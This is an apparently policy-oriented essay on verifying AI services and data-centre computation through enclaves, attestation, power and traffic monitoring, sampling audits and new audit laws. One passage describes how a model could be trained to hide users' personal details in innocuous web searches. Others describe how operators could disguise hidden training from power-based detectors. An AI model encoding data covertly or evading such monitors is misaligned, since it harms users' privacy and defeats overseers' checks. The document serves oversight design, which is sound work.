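According to its white paper, Meta guards against a rogue employee by building the software in restricted environments that record where each part came from, and by requiring more than one person to review changes. These controls make it harder for one employee to add a backdoor, but they don't help a user who suspects Meta itself, or who suspects a government that can give Meta orders. Google has relied mainly on outside audits. An audit gives a user good reason to trust the version that the auditors examined,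 but less reason to trust the next one.

A company could start by letting outsiders rebuild the two most important programs, the one that checks everything the machine loads and the one that controls what may leave it. An altered instruction elsewhere could then do less harm. Jer and extro's service suggests that a small team can at least write complete build instructions for a server image, though only an independent rebuild would confirm that they work. Apple would have to do this for far more code, but it also has far more engineers.

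### Can the weights and the code stay secret?

AI companies have strong reasons not to publish their weights. A competitor could copy the model, and anyone could remove its safeguards. Outsiders can usually verify a promise not to keep users' data without public weights. In a safe file format, weights are only numbers and can't open a file or a network connection, so if a reviewer finds that the surrounding program stores nothing, that finding holds for any weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes enclaves as a basis for systems that meet all parties' requirements, although *OpenPcc* criticizes the paper as only a high-level overview without a working implementation.

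The argument is weaker for a model with tools. Meta limits its model's web searches, but the model can still send up to 500 unencrypted characters per prompt, which could reveal something private. Someone who controlled the training could teach the model to hide personal details in harmless-looking searches, and no one could discover this by reviewing the program. Users can see the queries and would notice a clumsy attempt, but they might miss details that were encoded.

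Promises about how a model behaves depend directly on its weights. Publishing the weights would be of limited help, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading them. Tests are more useful, and an enclave allows them without disclosing the weights. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had begun trying this with a proprietary model.

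System prompts are different because anyone who reads one can see what the company has told the model to do. A company may worry that publishing its prompts would help people get round its rules, but secrecy may not prevent this, since users often get chatbots to reveal their prompts. The case for publication seems stronger for a service that summarises people's messages.

Companies disagree most about inference code, the software that runs the model. A company that has found a way to serve twice as many users per chip would lose part of its advantage by publishing it, and attackers could search the code for flaws. But this code handles every prompt unencrypted, so it is an obvious place to hide code that copies them. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to make the full serving software of its confidential product open source. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*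 (Kerner, 2026), independent auditors could then confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak data. The trade-secret argument is weaker for Meta because it runs its models with vLLM, an open-source program, though Meta has modified it.

A possible compromise is to publish only a wrapper around the secret code, a small program that anyone can rebuild. The wrapper would block the secret code from using a disk or network, pass the code's answer to the user and then erase the code's memory. A reviewer could then confirm where the data goes without reading the secret code. Google's system already restricts outgoing traffic, and NCC Group's *public report google private ai compute review* lists those restrictions among the things it examined.

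The wrapper has to erase the memory because data can also leak from one user to another inside the secret code. Jer and extro found an example in the source of their own model server, which caches recent pictures without separating one user's from another's. If the code had been secret, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing. Starting a fresh copy for every user would prevent such leaks, but loading a large model each time would be far too slow. The wrapper would instead have to keep the weights loaded and wipe everything else, which is harder to get right. Secret code could also signal information through the length or timing of its answers.

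Even a perfect wrapper would control only where the data goes. To confirm that a safety filter checked every answer, a regulator needs to inspect the filter and the code that calls it. The company could put both in the wrapper and keep the code that speeds up the model in the secret part.

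## Accounting for computation outside the attested machines

The checks described so far apply only to machines that send attestations. The sixth premise is that no relevant computation happens anywhere else. An AI company could serve the public from enclaves that run its audited model while secretly training another model on servers that send no attestations, and every attestation it did send would still be genuine.

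An attestation covers only the enclave that requested it, so it provides no evidence about machines in the next room or a second virtual machine on the same server. Apple's own servers rule out an unattested second virtual machine because their attestations cover the whole machine. But even that design does not account for servers that never send an attestation, or for undeclared chips.

### Accurate, compliant and complete

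Gloria Z imagines a company that declares every job its chips do. A declaration might state that at a certain time a server ran model M on input X and produced output Y, with hashes in place of the model and the data. A regulator would want the declarations to have three properties:

- **Accurate:** each job happened as described, with the stated model and the stated amount of computation.
- **Compliant:** each job followed the rules, for example by using an approved model with its safety filter on.
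- **Complete:** the company's chips did nothing else.

If the first five premises hold, enclaves provide good evidence of accuracy and compliance, because the measured software can write the declarations itself. They provide hardly any evidence of completeness, because accurate declarations of some jobs don't rule out other, undeclared jobs.

A regulator could ask the company to account for every chip's time. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs has 240,000 GPU-hours a day. Suppose the declarations add up to 237,600, and the company says the other 2,400 went on repairs and restarts. That may well be true, but the declarations still leave 1% of the GPU time unaccounted for. The company could also hide the gap by exaggerating. If it declares 100 GPU-hours for every 99 its jobs used, the total reaches 240,000 even though 2,400 GPU-hours remain available for undeclared work.

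### What one percent can do

Gloria Z wrote her analysis as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty with a "strict threshold" of 10²⁴ operations. She assumes that each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and that the operator hides 1% of 10,000 GPUs:

0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

She rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a very rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the hidden chips run at full speed day and night, which is rare in training. At 40% of full speed, they would need 289 days. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, a hidden 1% of the chips running at full speed would need less than 12 days.

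The threshold matters even more than the speed. A US executive order temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). The hidden 1% of 10,000 GPUs would take about 32 years to reach that threshold. But as algorithms improve, the same computation produces more capable models, so a threshold that is safe today may have to be lowered.

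By the same arithmetic, a verifier who wants to keep hidden work below 10²⁴ operations a year has to notice if 32 GPUs are missing from the accounts. That is 0.3% of 10,000 GPUs, or 0.03% of 100,000.

### Usage counters on the chip

The simplest remedy would be for each chip to count its own operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a small demonstration that the institute built that year with the security company Mithril. A model's owner leases it to a customer, who runs it in an Intel enclave on their own machine. The enclave reports to the owner how much computing the model does and lets the owner switch the model off. The developers said the demonstration was not necessarily deployable as it stood. It also counts only the leased model's work, so the customer could run anything else on the same machine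 uncounted.

GPUs already have chip-wide counters for quantities such as power, memory use and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used them to tell training from inference. The method was about 98% accurate on ordinary workloads, but its detection rate fell to 43% against the best method of disguising training.

A more basic problem is that the operator controls the machine that reads the counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server's privileged software can reset, forge or suppress the counters. A verifier would need a chip that signs its own totals and a way to read them that the operator can't interfere with, and neither exists yet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues) lists the amount of computation,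 the cluster's configuration and its location among the things such hardware could report, but leaves open how to implement this.

### Measuring power from outside

Computation uses electricity, which an inspector can measure with her own equipment, but the energy used per operation varies. On NVIDIA A100 GPUs, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that multiplying matrices at 16-bit precision took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the numbers in the matrices. An operator can run the declared job on numbers that take less energy to multiply, let the inspector assume they took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

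They turned this into a limit on how much an operator could hide. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can't exceed either of these:

energy limit: h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit: 2 × (1 − h)

The lowest energy measured for a hidden operation was 0.51 picojoules. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power a chip draws when idle. The factor of 2 is included because hidden work at 8-bit precision can run twice as fast as the declared work. The worst case for the inspector is h = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16. At that point, the machine could be doing more hidden operations than its full capacity at the declared precision, and the meter couldn't rule it out.

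Perhaps no operator could reach that limit. But in a test on a real GPU, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of its capacity while using no more energy than an honest run. More knowledge lowers the limit:

| What the inspector knows besides total energy | Hidden work she can't rule out | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| The precision of the declared work | 116% of capacity | 1 day |
| Also its energy use, from running it again | 34% | 3 days |
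| Also that hidden work uses as much energy as a real language model's layers | 7.1% | 16 days |
| Also that the chip was never cold | 5.9% | 20 days |

The last column applies these shares to Gloria Z's 10,000 GPUs. Its figures are rough, because the measurements come from one type of GPU and nobody has worked out the limit for many machines together. The lower three rows also require the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for finding it is ready to use. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about 100%. Total energy is therefore far too coarse a measure to detect a missing 1%.

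The pattern of power use over time reveals much more. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a current probe on one GPU's power supply to make 1,610 recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Its classifier recognised training with 97% accuracy. It did worse when the operator mixed small amounts of training into ordinary inference, but a second test designed for this case restored detection to at least 98%.

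*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector that doesn't require examples of cheating. It was built from recordings of an H200 GPU's supply current during permitted work only (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle), and it raised an alarm whenever the current looked unlike those recordings. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

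One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate. But if 10,000 GPUs each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day, and even a rate a hundred times lower would mean 270. The alarms also don't distinguish training from other undeclared activity, which might be harmless.

The more worrying weakness is that permitted work has to be recorded on the operator's chip. The detector's alarm threshold came from about 28 minutes of such recordings. When Kimpson slipped 90 seconds of training into them, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A test with undisguised training didn't reveal the problem, because the detector still caught that. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and then test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work. The experiment also used only one GPU and a model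 with 168 million parameters, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector.

A single power meter for the whole building would take much less equipment than a probe on every GPU. Large training runs have a rhythm in their power draw, because thousands of GPUs compute together and then exchange results, roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still detected at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result.

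These figures are encouraging for a rule against turning a whole data centre over to training, but they are poor evidence about a hidden 1%. The simulated run used 90% of the peak power that went to AI work, and the simulation treated smaller training runs, which together used 5%, as normal background. Other machinery with a regular cycle of about a second could also set off the alarm.

### Watching the cables and the memory

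*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, is based on the idea that hidden work is of little use to an operator who can't get the results out. Inspectors would put network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, on the links between groups of AI servers and the outside world. The taps would hash everything that passes and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator would keep the data and have to produce any part of it that the inspectors later ask for. If the operator sends something different, the hashes won't match.

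Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for this purpose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The gateway also removes hidden signals in the timing of messages and in their metadata. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts.

Some leakage would remain, such as through radio signals or the power lines. According to the working draft, holding such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than stopping them entirely. At one kilobit per second, a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25 years to leak out. But that rate is also enough to send about 125 characters of text a second, which is faster than most people read. The taps would therefore do much more to stop someone from moving a secretly trained model out of the building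 than from using it there. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk.

Memory challenges are another way to detect hidden work. The verifier fills part of a GPU's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, she demands a calculation that uses all of this data and sets a short deadline for the answer. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a hidden model, the answer arrives late. Monfared and colleagues tested this on an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block of data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's own. Loading a model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the block out and caused a visible delay.

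A smaller model could fit into the remaining space, and the honest customer loses the use of the 60 gigabytes. The researchers set no formal threshold for when an answer counts as late and did not measure how often the test would be wrong. The method may be more useful for clearing machines between jobs. A verifier could fill all of the memory with random data and check that the data is there, which proves that the memory holds nothing else. The working draft estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours if their disks are included.

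### Recomputing a random sample

Meters and taps can reveal inconsistencies in a company's account. An auditor can check a particular declaration by rerunning the job, and doing this inside an enclave needn't expose the model or the data. As in AFTUNE, the company first commits to hashes, the auditor then picks jobs at random, and the enclave reruns them.

Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the enclave's results match exactly only if it repeats the steps in the same order. To do that, it needs to know the type of chip, the software versions, how the company split the model across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. According to the working draft, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during inference, and the company can log it as a single number. A commenter on the draft objected that keeping every program in a data centre this predictable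 would be a huge burden. After the draft's author defended the method, the commenter accepted it for inference but maintained that training would be much harder. AFTUNE avoids the need for an exact match by tolerating small rounding differences.

If a share p of the declarations is false and the auditor checks n of them, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Declarations checked | 0.1% are false | 0.01% are false |
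|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of declarations hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. An auditor who checks 3,000 jobs a day gets the same protection whether the company runs a million jobs or a billion. If the company falsifies one job in 10,000, she has a 95% chance of catching it within ten days.

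These figures assume that each check gives a clear answer. If the company invents 1% of its jobs, any invented job the auditor picks will fail the check. If it instead exaggerates the computation in every job by 1%, every declaration she picks is false, but she notices only if she can measure the computation precisely enough to detect a 1% difference. If she samples from the company's own list, she can't pick a job it never declared. This is a good reason to sample from the traffic the taps recorded instead, which would include any hidden job that sent anything through the cables.

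Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical. One system took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters correctly processed 2,048 tokens. A single proof can cover a whole finished request, so each token doesn't need its own. According to the working draft, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, a verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of that day's requests broke the rules. This estimate is for a small model, though, and such proofs don't yet exactly reproduce the rounding of ordinary AI chips.

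### When monitoring threatens privacy

Recomputation conflicts with a promise to delete data. An auditor can rerun the marking of last Tuesday's essays only if the tutoring service has kept them, but the service promised its pupils that it would erase each essay after marking it.

A compromise would be to draw the sample within minutes. The service would keep the few chosen essays, encrypted so that only the auditing enclave could read them, and delete the rest. But nobody could then go back to old records with better tools, an ability the working draft counts as an advantage of its system.

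More detailed measurements can also reveal more sensitive information. Usage counters and sensitive probes can both leak secrets from an enclave, and researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic field around a GPU. A meter for the whole building is much less intrusive but the least likely to detect a hidden 1% of computation. One way to limit what leaks is to analyse the readings inside the data centre and send out only an alarm.

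### From a single user to rival states

A pupil who uses the tutoring service doesn't need to know what all of the company's chips are doing. If the company secretly trains another model on other machines, her essay is just as private as long as it never reaches them. For her, the sixth premise is about where the attested software sends data. A reviewer can read the list of permitted destinations, and each one should either provide its own attestation or appear in the privacy notice.

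What a regulator needs to verify depends on the rule. If every public answer must come from an audited model, users' devices can enforce most of the rule by refusing to connect to servers without the right attestation, and the regulator can test compliance by posing as a customer. Accounting for all of a company's computation matters much more when the rule covers training or models that the company uses internally. But a regulator can also demand purchase records and electricity bills, visit without notice and protect employees who report violations. For example, if the chip supplier sold the company 10,000 GPUs and the company declares 9,900, the regulator can ask about the other 100 without measuring power use.

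States checking each other can rely on much less. One government may own the data centre, control the company and help to hide the evidence, and the chip maker may be colluding too. The working draft therefore avoids enclaves. At least three small clusters, inside the data centre but cut off from its network, would recompute each sample. The host country, the inspecting country and a third party would each trust one of them. A result could leave only if all three agreed. Glass fibre splitters, which are simple enough to inspect under a microscope, would let both sides see exactly what came out. Neither country would have to trust the other's chips, but both would depend on guards, cameras and inspections.

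In their 2025 report for Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation under such agreements today, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines simple verification devices in each data centre with a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for running confidential computations. Gloria Z is more doubtful, and lists the completeness of declarations among the problems with "no settled design". The tests so far support her view more, since they involve single GPUs or simulations, and the simplest measurement, total energy, did badly. But most of these tests date from 2026, and the methods could improve a lot in five years because the field is so new.

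All of this equipment has to be inside a data centre that inspectors know about. A commenter on the working draft pointed out that the approach fails if a government can build other data centres in secret. The author agreed, but treated this as a separate and largely political problem. Satellite images and intelligence work can reveal a very large site, but Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The 100 GPUs in Gloria Z's example would draw perhaps 150 kilowatts with cooling, no more than a large supermarket. Inspectors would probably have to find them by tracking chips from the factory onwards.

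## Who would have to do the work

Closing these gaps takes work from companies that mostly answer to their own customers. A customer can already rent a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU and run an open model on it herself. She can also use a phone feature such as Private Cloud Compute, whose maker has built in the checks, or buy confidential inference from a smaller provider such as Cohere. But if she sends a prompt to one of the best-known models through its ordinary programming interface (API), she probably gets no attestation back.

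*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of twenty ways to govern AI while people are using it, from counting tokens to suspending a service. The paper examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock for attested inference. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves for customers' own software, but neither offered enclave execution through its model API. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference.

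The companies' documents date from 22 May 2026, so the paper doesn't cover anything they launched later. It also leaves out Microsoft's Azure, because Ansari regards the Azure OpenAI service as OpenAI's own product with Microsoft's business controls around it. Google has since agreed to run attested AI for Apple, but ordinary Vertex customers don't benefit from that agreement.

Ansari estimates that attested inference is two to three years from wide use and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. This view seems right for a model that fits in one server, but it is too optimistic for a model spread over several servers, because confidential mode still blocks the fast network links that large clusters rely on.

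### Will customers pay for it?

One hopeful argument is that regulators can leave much of the work to the market. Companies want private AI, which needs attestation and inspectable software, and auditors can use both. Regulators would then only have to write a checklist for technology that already exists.

Apple, Meta and Google probably built their systems because people care about privacy. But business customers can often rely on a contractual promise instead, which is cheaper. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default and offers zero data retention as an option. A bank whose lawyers accept a zero-retention clause has little reason to pay extra for evidence from hardware.

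Providers may also hesitate because of these logs. A company that can't see prompts can't search them for signs that someone is planning a cyberattack. It could move the abuse check into the enclave and attest that the check ran, which is close to what a regulator would want. But reviewers would then need to see the check, and the company may worry that publishing it would teach people how to evade it.

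The second step, that private AI needs the same parts, is about half true. Of the fields sketched earlier for an AI attestation, a customer who wants privacy needs the ones on freshness, the connection, the hardware, the machine and the software. She doesn't need to know which model answered, since a service could replace its model every night and still be private. Filter thresholds and audit scores don't affect her privacy either, and she doesn't benefit from an account of everything else the company's chips are doing.

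Still, the shared half of the work includes the chips and the protocols, which a regulator could hardly commission alone. Once a service produces attestations, adding a hash of the model takes little extra work.

The weakest step is the last one, that these parts suit auditors, because an auditor also has to suspect the company itself. Ansari checked each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as the company that deploys the model or the person who uses it. Attested inference was adequate against two, partly effective against six and inadequate against one, and the other three didn't apply. None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a deployer with the capabilities of a state. These ratings are mostly one author's judgements. A second rater checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were.

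Companies also have no need to fund protection that only regulators want. Suppose defending against memory interposers slowed every server by 10%. A cloud company would need about 11% more servers to do the same work (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11), and a customer who already trusts the company's guards would pay more and gain nothing. Companies will probably stop improving enclaves once they are good enough for that customer.

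### Locked hardware

Some critics oppose any building on this technology, whoever funds the work. They point out that companies have long used similar methods to control what people do with their own devices, for example to prevent them from copying films or installing unapproved programs on their phones. They also expect governments to turn any monitoring system into a surveillance tool, however private it is at first.

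When users' phones check a company's servers, the users gain some power over the company, but the company gains power over users when its servers check their phones and refuse to serve those running unapproved software. The cryptography is nearly the same in both cases, so standards written for one purpose will help with the other.

A law could require attestation only from large data centres and leave personal devices alone. That would address most of the objection for now, though a later government could extend the law. A public log would help a little, because people could see that the software had changed, even though they couldn't stop the change.

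### The case that enclaves can improve

Regulators may not have to settle for the enclaves on sale today. After the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks of 2025, the essay *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* appeared on the forum of Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain. Flashbots' field depends heavily on enclaves, which assemble 40% of Ethereum's blocks (the batches in which it records transactions), according to the essay.

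The essay criticizes people for judging purely cryptographic methods by what they might do in five to ten years, but enclaves by a few products already on the market. It attributes many known breaks to weak demand, including those that became possible when Intel gave up replay protection for speed. Processors guess ahead at their next instructions, which is a well-known source of leaks. Researchers have designed safer ways to do this, but chip makers never built them. Buyers of server chips won't accept more than a few percent lower performance or higher prices for security.

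The most rigorous work on physical security has gone into small, cheap chips for bank cards and SIM cards. The essay argues that recent research makes these defences practical for much more complex chips. It also says the hardware industry has taken legal action against researchers who exposed flaws, which slowed efforts to find and fix them.

This argument gives good reason to think enclaves can improve, but weaker reason to think they will. According to the essay, Intel's enclaves have already lost a protection they used to have. Improvement depends on someone paying for the slower, safer version.

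Blockchain projects might do some of this work. Anyone may run a machine for such a project, so its threat model can resemble a regulator's, in which a stranger owns the hardware and could make money by cheating. For now, most projects avoid the problem by using cloud servers.

The essay also suggests relying less on enclaves. In multi-party computation, several computers work together on data that none of them can read alone. Versions that withstand cheating participants are orders of magnitude less efficient than versions that assume everyone follows the rules. Running the participants in enclaves makes cheating harder, so the efficient version may be enough. ZIPNet is a system of this general kind, and someone who breaks one of its enclaves can stop the service but can't read the messages. This kind of protection is harder to provide for a large language model, because some machine has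 to decrypt the model to run it.

### What chip makers and cloud companies control

Only the chip maker can change how a processor encrypts its memory. Cloud companies can secure the building and AI developers can protect a few keys in software, but neither can make the chip detect that its memory is out of date. So far, AMD plans no mitigations for interposers, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements move the work to the machine's owner.

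One compromise is an optional mode with slower but better protected memory. Only customers who needed the evidence would have to accept the lower speed, but the chipmaker would still have to add the circuits for it to every chip. Intel already sells an optional stronger mode of TDX, although that mode didn't stop DDRop from forging measurements.

Documentation would be much cheaper. A chip maker could publish how its startup checks work, which Intel has not done, without publishing the full chip design. Outsiders would then probably find some flaws sooner.

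Chip makers could also change who can use their certifying keys. A maker could divide a key among five custodians in different countries, so that signing a certificate would require any three of them. A government that controlled only one or two custodians couldn't order a forgery. Dividing only the root key would achieve little, because the keys below it are in regular use certifying individual chips. If those keys were divided too, three custodians would have to approve every batch of chips, which would be inconvenient but feasible. Caliptra, the makers' main joint project on open designs, reached version 2.1 in 2025 but doesn't settle who guards these keys.

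Cloud companies have to pass the evidence on to the customer. An API could return an attestation when a connection opens, and the customer's software could refuse to send a prompt without it. Google already provides attestations to Apple's devices, but not to Vertex customers.

Location evidence needs similar work. Ansari found that several services let customers choose the region that handles their requests, and some log that region. These logs show where the company accepted and routed a request but not which hardware did the computation, so they wouldn't reveal if a request were diverted to another building. The cloud company could add the kind of certificate for chip numbers that *TEE Anchor* proposes.

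### What AI developers could publish now

A developer could publish the hash of each model's weights on the day it releases the model. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, takes very little computation and needs no enclave. Once it is published, the developer could not later claim to have tested a different model.

Some developers already publish results from tests for dangerous abilities. Ansari found such reports at two of the three companies studied most closely, but describes them as neither independent nor cryptographically attested. Developers could at least tie each report to a particular file by including the model's hash. An auditor on the company's premises could then hash the weights on a server and compare the result with the published hash. She would have to trust the computer that calculated the hash, though an enclave could later do that calculation. A company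 that serves the model at several levels of precision would have to publish a hash for each.

Publishing the software that runs the model is harder because it contains trade secrets. One effort to watch is Cohere's announced plan to open its serving software. For private evaluations, the most relevant effort is Google DeepMind's August 2026 pilot, but it covers one company's model and doesn't show that ordinary users receive the same model.

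Standards bodies would have to decide what these identifiers mean. The IETF is still working on how to link attestation to connections. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2026 guide helps buyers but doesn't define an AI model's identity, and the consortium has retired its prototype for attested connections.

Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, on 9 November, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. That format would be a natural place for a model's hash and an attestation, but the declaration mentions neither attestation nor hardware, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA didn't sign it.

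### Outside researchers and public money

Security researchers can find mistakes that a company has missed or would prefer not to discuss. Egan (2025) warned in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a talk at a USENIX security conference, that chip makers and cloud companies were designing protections for AI with limited input from the wider security community. Egan asked for help with secure links between chips, protected memory on AI accelerators, and attestation and key management that work efficiently across clusters. The relay attacks published in 2026 support the warning, since companies had shipped attested connections before anyone formally analysed them.

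Researchers need practical support from companies as well as an invitation. Interposers are cheap, but a server with eight protected GPUs costs far more than most university groups can afford. Companies could lend out servers, provide test accounts without the limits that hampered research on Apple's live service, and promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. They could also pay for the routine work that bug bounties don't reward.

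Two groups have tried to turn the remaining problems into a research programme. O'Gara and nine colleagues presented theirs at a workshop on technical AI governance in July 2025. They drew on an earlier interdisciplinary meeting and considered both chips that report on their use and chips that enforce rules. They listed open questions but did not include a budget or prototype.

In their 2025 essay *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose an open, publicly backed programme of about $30 million over three years. It could follow the model of DARPA, the US military's research agency, with several teams competing on different designs, or it could be a focused research organisation, a temporary non-profit with one technical goal, which they expect to move faster.

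The programme would add a small "guarantee processor" to an AI chip. The processor would sit behind an interlock on the chip's data path, so it could check what the chip did without relying on the rest of the hardware. A tamper-detecting enclosure would surround the chip and the processor. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and stop working.

This design addresses two of the hardest problems. Its enclosure defends against interposers, a protection that server chips lack. A processor on the data path could also count all of its chip's work, whereas an enclave's report covers only the enclave itself. The design couldn't account for older chips or for chips hidden in an undeclared building.

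Ammann and Dalrymple don't expect the market to build this technology in time, because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and companies tend to undersupply public goods such as security. They compare AI to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers couldn't tell how far a car had travelled. Dishonest sellers learned to wind odometers back, so the comparison also implies a risk of tampering, though they don't draw that lesson from it.

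Ammann and Dalrymple's case for public money seems strong. The programme would cost $10 million a year, and its main output would be evidence that competitors and governments could share. But the $30 million total would pay only for a mature prototype, which industry would have to turn into a product. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish in 2030, and chips with the new parts would arrive later still. Most of the data centres that Ammann and Dalrymple hoped to influence might be full by then.

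The proposal also strengthens the objection to locked hardware. The same device could block the training of a model above a set size without a licence, or apply different rules depending on where the chip is. A programme could fund reporting first and leave enforcement for a separate political decision, but a chip that accepts updates might later gain the ability to enforce rules.

### Do the new audit duties create demand?

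Regulators could create the demand that private customers don't. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signers agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

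The accord's commitments don't appear to include providing hardware evidence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the commitments in all four layers, and none of the quoted text mentions attestation. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how to run the tests or whether anyone must publish the results.

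The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. California and New York have similar laws but don't require such audits, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

| | White House accord | Illinois act | Paris Declaration |
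|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding? | No | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Outside review | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Support for independent evaluators where appropriate |
| What becomes public | Nothing required | Summary and redacted report | Non-sensitive evaluation findings |
| Attestation | Absent from the text quoted by The Tribune | Not in the rules for developers | Not mentioned |

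The Illinois audit checks whether a company has followed the act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, and an auditor can do much of that with documents and interviews. The act also lets companies protect their secrets more simply than with an enclave, by requiring the auditor to read sensitive material on their premises without copying it or taking notes. Companies therefore have less reason to pay for an enclave that would let the auditor run tests without seeing the model.

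The state may learn less than the auditor. The act's text requires the developer to give the state a redacted copy of the report, whereas Cooley's summary says that two state offices must get the report. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Publishing a hash of the full version would take a few minutes and no special hardware, and would let a court check later that nobody had rewritten it.

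Enclaves would be more useful between audits. Under the accord, auditors are asked to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but a single visit is weak evidence about the rest of the year. For example, a company could switch off a safety filter for its largest customer after an auditor finds it working, then switch it on again before she returns. Documents might not reveal this, but an attested record of whether the filter checked each answer could.

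The Illinois act could accommodate such records without an amendment. It requires developers to explain how they use national and international standards, and auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. If a standards body defined a good AI attestation, auditors might start to expect one. The act also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form so that others can verify claims about models more easily.

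Auditors would need to learn how to judge the evidence. The act requires experience with experts in frontier model safety but doesn't mention hardware security. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the 2028 start left roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise and infrastructure. By early December 2026, about 13 months remained. If Ansari's estimate is right, the first audits will probably take place before attested inference is widely available.

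Existing practice is far behind what enclaves make possible. Morrison, a federal health regulator for 17 years, reports in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (2025) that companies in that field still submit test reports as PDFs and sometimes paste in screenshots. Morrison now works for EQTY Lab, which sells software that produces signed certificates inside enclaves. In a demonstration with MindEye2, a research model for medical imaging, the certificates recorded the code, data and benchmarks, and an outside auditor could check them without seeing the model. The company puts the computing overhead at 10%. It developed the software with NVIDIA and Intel, so the certificates still depend on the chip makers. The certificates also can't show that the benchmarks were the right ones.

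Auditors could also use tools from OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for studying data and models that their owners keep private. Shared tools matter because an auditor who used the inspected company's own checking program would again have to trust the company.

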